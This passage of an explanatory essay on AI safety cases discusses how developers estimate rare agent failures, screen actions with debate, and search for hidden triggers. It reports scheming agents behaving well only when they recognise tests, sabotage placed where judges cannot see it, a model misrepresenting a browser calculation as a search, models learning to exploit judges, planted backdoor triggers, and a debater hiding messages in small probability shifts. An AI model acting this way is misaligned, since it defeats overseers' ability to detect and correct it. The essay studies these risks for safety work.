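RARETRAP used 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have found about one response of the kind being measured. For GPT-5.4, RARETRAP estimated a rate of 1.3% from 1,900 prompts. Eshra and colleagues checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but did not check it for much rarer events.

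Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated rate of very long responses was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Working in stages also requires a score that rises as the model gets closer to failure. Length provides such a score, but there may not be one for false measurements. When an agent correctly records 0.31, the company can't tell how close it came to recording 0.13, so it would have no obvious way to choose which cases to take to the next stage.

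### Replaying real use

Developers can make tests more representative by basing them on real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model wrote the next response, and another AI model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of responses with each kind as a forecast for the new model, then compared the forecast with the model's behaviour after release.

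The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The forecasts did well partly because many rates hardly changed between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did no worse overall. The simulation was more useful for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

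The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. But their search of simulated conversations would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

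The method is unlikely to detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as three per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Testing more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, and correcting for the uneven sampling, might help. But old conversations may not reveal risks that come from a new model's abilities.

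The research agent would be harder to simulate than a chatbot because it runs code and uses tools. Testing it on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses in simulations based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other aids, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

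The company could replay its agent's past runs up to each critical action and let the new agent take the next step. But a year's runs contain only 40 critical actions. Replaying each one 300 times would produce 12,000 responses but still cover only 40 situations. If all the responses were correct, the company would know that the agent rarely fails in those situations. The agent could still fail every time in about 7% of critical situations, or about three times a year.

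### Missed failures and recognised tests

These methods all require that the developer knows what situations the system will face and how often, that the developer can recognise harm when it occurs, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The first condition can fail when people change how they use the system, even if judges are reliable and the system has no hidden aims.

The other two conditions can be added to the rule of three. Let v be the share of failures that the judges recognise. Let w be the share of tests that the system treats as real, and suppose that it never fails in the others. After n trials with no recognised failures, the limit on the real failure rate becomes

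p < 3 / (n × v × w).

With perfect judges and a system that treats every test as real, 12,000 clean trials give the original limit of 0.025%. If the judges recognise only one failure in ten, the limit rises to 0.25%. If the system also treats only one test in ten as real, the limit rises to 2.5%, which means a chance of up to 64% of at least one failure in the year's 40 critical actions. If the judges recognise no failures or the system treats no tests as real, the trials give no limit.

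For actions that people cannot judge, v may be very low once training has removed the mistakes that judges catch. A test that finds no failures could then mean only that the agent has learned to satisfy its judges. Estimating rare events more efficiently doesn't solve this problem, because reweighted samples, staged estimates and replayed conversations all need a way to identify failures.

The company could test the agent on tasks with known answers, such as reporting a measurement that separate equipment had already recorded. This would work well for detecting false measurements, but less well for judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. The company could also plant errors in finished work to see how many the judges find. It could then estimate v for the kinds of error the testers thought of, but v might be close to zero for others.

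The main problem with testing a scheming system is that ordinary tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of tests, it identified 98.9% to 100% of those in each category as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations. Much of the evidence that a record was a test came from obvious features, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but a scheming system would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised one.

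Replaying real conversations greatly reduces this problem. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Replays are also preferable in theory, because a system that receives exactly the input it would receive in real use cannot choose to behave differently. For a research agent, however, imitated tool responses might reveal the test, and earlier tests found that models recognised sabotage scenarios more easily than ordinary work.

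Even a perfect replay can test only situations like those that have already occurred. A scheming agent could plan to behave well until something new happened, such as gaining access to a system it had never been allowed to use. Sampling from an unsafe version would not reveal this plan unless the developer also tested the new situation. The developer might notice the plan in the agent's written reasoning, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to follow or learn to hide their intentions.

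## Reducing the harm from the errors that remain

A developer who cannot measure how often the research agent fails on critical actions may still be able to stop some of those failures from doing harm. This matters most when the stakes are high, because retraining then comes too late. Claims 3 and 4 of the safety case both fail as a result, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to happen with the most dangerous superhuman systems. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler divides the alignment problem into overseeing a system well enough to train it and keeping it from causing catastrophes. Debate addresses the first part. Buhl and colleagues hope that related methods could help with the second, but they are "far from confident" in them.

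### Judging actions before the agent takes them

In the original sketch, debates judge actions the agent has already taken. Buhl and colleagues suggest judging proposed actions instead. The agent would propose its next step, two models would debate whether it was the right one, and the agent would take it only if the verdict was favourable. Rejected proposals could still serve as training examples, so the agent could learn from mistakes without carrying them out.

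Screening would block the mistakes behind the first term of the regret bound, hk√T + hε′T, because judges recognise them, but it would let through those behind the second term, which judges approve. This fits the view of Buhl and colleagues that screening might be enough to repair claim 3 but could only partly repair claim 4.

The judges would also have to decide quickly and without seeing any results. The agent takes 2,000 actions in 12 hours, or about one every 22 seconds.

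Buhl and colleagues hope to reduce losses further by generating many candidate actions for each step. Whether this helps depends on how the system chooses among them. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is wrong, and the judge scores a tenth of the wrong ones higher than any correct action and rejects the rest. If the agent proposes one candidate at a time and takes the first that the judge accepts, about 0.01% of its actions will be wrong. If it proposes 20 and takes the one with the highest score, about 0.2% will be wrong. That is twice the error rate with no judge, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong action to get the highest score.

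Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* tested this kind of selection on 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, and a weaker model scored them. On the programming questions, choosing the best-scoring of several answers raised the judge's approval rate but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic that attacked each answer removed the decline in programming accuracy. Letting the writer then reply to the critic helped in programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy in mathematics.

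Most of these results come from questions that Sonnet answered correctly less than 60% of the time, so they are weak evidence about an agent that errs once in 1,000 actions. Generating all the answers, critiques and replies cost about $500 per question. At that price, screening one 12-hour run would cost $1 million, though a working system would need far fewer samples. Training on debates, rather than only using them to select answers, seems to have similarly mixed effects. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* reports that answers became more accurate while models also learned to exploit the judge.

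### Repeating the check

The sketch's company uses a paper only if it passes several debates in a row, and a developer could treat critical actions the same way. Suppose 0.1% of the agent's actions are wrong and three checks each miss 10% of the errors. If the checks miss errors independently, the share of actions that are wrong and undetected is

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The agent would make about two such errors a year instead of 2,000.

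But some errors may be invisible to every check. Let s be the share of errors that no check can detect, m the share of the other errors that each check misses, and n the number of checks. Then

undetected error rate = ε × [s + (1 − s) × m^n].

Extra checks shrink only the part that contains m^n. The table uses three checks and an error rate of 0.1%.

| How the checks miss errors | Undetected error rate | Undetected errors per year |
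|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10%, independently | 0.0001% | 2 |
| Each misses 10%, and half of those are invisible to all three | 0.005% | 100 |
| Each misses the same 10% | 0.01% | 200 |
| A fifth of errors are invisible to all three, and each check misses 10% of the rest | 0.02% | about 400 |

Each check misses 10% of errors in all of the first three rows, so a developer who tested each check separately could not tell those rows apart. Planting errors could show whether the checks miss the same ones, within the limits described earlier. In the last row, even 100 checks would leave 400 errors undetected each year, and these could include all 40 critical actions. To guarantee less than one undetected critical failure a year, the invisible share would have to be below one error in 2,000.

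There is some evidence that judges share blind spots, as Yue and Vance's five strict judges did. In a follow-up to Arcadia's experiment, Pfau found that averaging the judge's score over several critiques helped a great deal, while using only the harshest critique usually made little difference. Averaging reduces random variation between critiques, but it cannot expose a flaw that none of them mentions.

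Training can also increase the share of errors that go undetected. If the same debates train the agent and screen its actions, the remaining errors are mostly ones that the debates miss, and more checks with the same blind spots would not catch them.

The company could keep some checks out of training and build them differently, for example with another developer's model or a separate measuring instrument. Pfau argues, without measurements, that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that closely related models would lose this protection. Measuring shared errors is difficult even on questions with known answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* finds strong evidence that debate improves rewards in code, logic and mathematics, but its researchers had to abandon three datasets because the supposedly correct answers were unreliable.

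Repeated checks also reject good work. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct actions, three independent checks would together reject about 14%, or 285 actions in a run. After a rejection, the agent could stop, ask a mentor for help, or propose something else. Proposing something else is risky if the agent can try without limit, since a wrong action that passes one time in 1,000 will probably get through after enough slightly different attempts.

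### Eliciting bad contexts

Screening happens after the agent has proposed an action. Developers could instead search beforehand for situations in which it would propose something harmful. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, imagine an agent that behaves well in one situation but would insert a security flaw into code in a related one. They want a method that starts from the first situation and finds the second. Checking a candidate situation should be easier than finding one, because developers can run the model on the new text and see what it does.

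Giving critical actions more weight in training requires a list of them, and such a method could provide it, at least for actions on which the agent would fail. But the list would have to be nearly complete. If the agent would fail in all 40 critical situations and the search found 36, the other four could still cost the company 4 million units a year. Buhl and colleagues also hope to use elicitation to detect exploration hacking, and to build training data close enough to real use that the agent's behaviour changes little after deployment.

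In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested search methods on small language models with known hidden triggers. One model answered science questions wrongly whenever the word "flower" appeared. The search program could use the model's internals, and it changed the text one token at a time, keeping changes that made the bad behaviour more likely without making the text too unnatural. The better of two methods recovered the one-word trigger in 5.1% of cases. Neither method recovered either of the longer triggers, "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower".

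Longer triggers are hard to find because finding one correct word has no visible effect until the others are also correct. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^14 three-word phrases, far too many to try. The methods also failed on a model that gave wrong answers when a system log indicated an audit, and that behavior is closer to how a scheming system might act.

The search worked much better once Graham and colleagues knew what to look for. They used examples of the audit trigger to train a detector on the model's internal activity, then searched for text that activated the detector. This produced the hidden behaviour in almost 100% of cases. But a developer with such examples would already know the dangerous context, so developers still need a way to find the right internal signal without them.

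In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrain a small part of the model to expose hidden behaviour. Retraining changes the model, so even if it exposed a hidden behaviour, the developer might still not know which situations would trigger it in the original.

It is also unclear what counts as a bad context. One reader of the original proposal objected that a language model can be made to produce almost any output if its input is optimised enough, so a developer could never show that no bad context exists. Irving, Bloom and Korbak want to exclude such artificial attacks and look for situations that the agent might meet without an attacker, but they have no precise definition of these situations. Another reader doubted that a model would have a ready list of situations in which it would misbehave, since it might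 have to reason about each one as it arose.

Even after developers find a bad context, training may not remove the underlying problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that when narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned, common remedies can hide the misalignment so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model might then behave well in every context the developer had found and badly in others. By late 2026, attempts to find bad contexts had worked only partially, and mainly in small models where researchers had planted the behaviour.

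### Making choices harder to exploit

Some harmful plans contain no bad action for a check or a search to find. For example, a misaligned agent choosing among several equally good experiments might recommend the one least likely to expose it. Hilton, Pfau and Irving proposed *unexploitable search* in May 2025 to prevent this. It trains a writer against an inspector that secretly picks a property to treat as bad, so the writer does best by choosing unpredictably among good answers.

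Rewarding variety directly would be simpler, but a coding agent could earn that reward by varying its variable names while leaving the same security flaw every time. In the game, the inspector can target the flaw, so superficial variety doesn't protect the agent.

Even under ideal conditions, the game guarantees only that at least half of the writer's answers are good. That guarantee would be little use for a critical action, where one bad answer could cause a disaster. It could help more against a plan that needs many choices to go a particular way. If each choice independently goes that way half the time, a plan that needs ten such choices succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and one that needs 20 succeeds about once in a million.

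Nobody knows whether trained models with limited computing power would come close to this result. One commenter preferred to penalise an agent for departing from what a capable person would do next. A co-author replied that this would need human demonstrations and would hold the agent back once it surpassed people. The co-author also said a persuasive test would be to take a model trained to write insecure code, train it on the game, and see whether the rate of security flaws returns to normal. There appear to be no published results from such a test, so unexploitable search remains an idea.

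*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that a debater can keep winning while pursuing a hidden aim. For instance, a debater might correctly show that a bridge is unsafe, but choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

In one form of doubly-efficient debate, one debater reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge inaccurate reports. The first debater can encode a hidden message by shifting every report slightly up or down. In the simplest case the theorem covers, it can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400 and still win about as often as an honest debater. The amount of information the debater reveals grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift, until it has revealed the whole message.

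Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger also object to the average shift over the last W steps. The smallest shift the challenger can reliably catch is proportional to 1/√W, so a window 100 times longer lets it catch shifts one-tenth as large. With this check, a debater whose shifts exceed the limit wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim wins at least three in five. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of hiding information. A debater that alternated upward and downward shifts in a prearranged pattern could keep the average near zero.

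### Inferring good intent from a low error rate

A developer might not need to catch every remaining error if the system has no harmful goals. Buhl and colleagues see a proven low error rate as some evidence that a system has no such goals.

There is a reasonable case that a highly accurate agent will not save its remaining errors for sabotage. An agent cannot learn a separate answer for each of millions of situations in training, so it has to learn something that carries over from one to another. A general tendency to answer correctly is a simpler explanation of 99.9% accuracy than a tendency to answer correctly except when sabotage would serve its goals. A scheming agent would also have to keep recognising where its judges fail, while training penalised it each time it misjudged this. And if people overlook fewer serious mistakes than trivial ones, it would have few opportunities to do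 harm.

But a scheming system could satisfy the same bound. Buhl and colleagues describe one that causes harm only where the judges cannot detect it. Because the judges approve its harmful actions, it gives up no reward by taking them. An exploration guarantee shows only that a system is not passing up reward, so even a perfect guarantee would not expose this one.

Some invented probabilities show what the bound can contribute. Suppose that before training the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent will be well-intentioned, a 15% chance that it will have careless habits, and a 5% chance that it will scheme. Suppose also that a well-intentioned or scheming agent would meet the error bound 90% of the time, but a careless one only 1% of the time. If the agent meets the bound, the probability of scheming is

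(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 5.9%.

Meeting the bound lowers the probability of carelessness from 15% to 0.2% but slightly raises the probability of scheming. If a scheming agent would meet the bound only 9% of the time, the probability of scheming would instead fall to about 0.6%. The inference therefore depends on how hard it is to scheme without exceeding the bound, which nobody has measured.

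Irving, who helped write the sketch, has since expressed doubts about relying on good behaviour to carry over to new situations. Irving told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model from around 2022 that developers had trained to answer factual questions without racist content. After they also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Better models may generalise better, but Irving thinks developers rely on this too much. Irving also sees no strong argument that a model which cheats in small ways would behave well once it realised it could carry out a much larger harmful plan.

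### Adding evidence of other kinds

Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the training argument with evidence about the model's internals and its behaviour in tests, such as those where it appears able to misbehave unobserved. Estimates of rare failures could also contribute. If the arguments have different weaknesses, together they might support a reasonable safety case even though each is flawed.

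Suppose the company has a test of the model's internals that flags 80% of scheming agents and 5% of others. If the agent from the previous example passes, the probability that it is scheming falls from 5.9% to about 1.3%. Passing a second test with the same accuracy would reduce it to about 0.3% if the two tests missed schemers independently, but it would stay above 1% if the second test missed the same schemers as the first. Researchers who develop both tests on the same artificially trained schemers have little reason to expect the tests to miss schemers independently.

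Resolution is combining theories of learning, scalable oversight and studies of model behaviour. Its founders do not know of any single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and hope that partial success in one could fill gaps in another. For example, a theory of how networks learn might show when training is most likely to change a model's motives, and scalable oversight could then concentrate on those periods. That would give the developer some evidence about why the model behaves well, which an error rate alone cannot provide.
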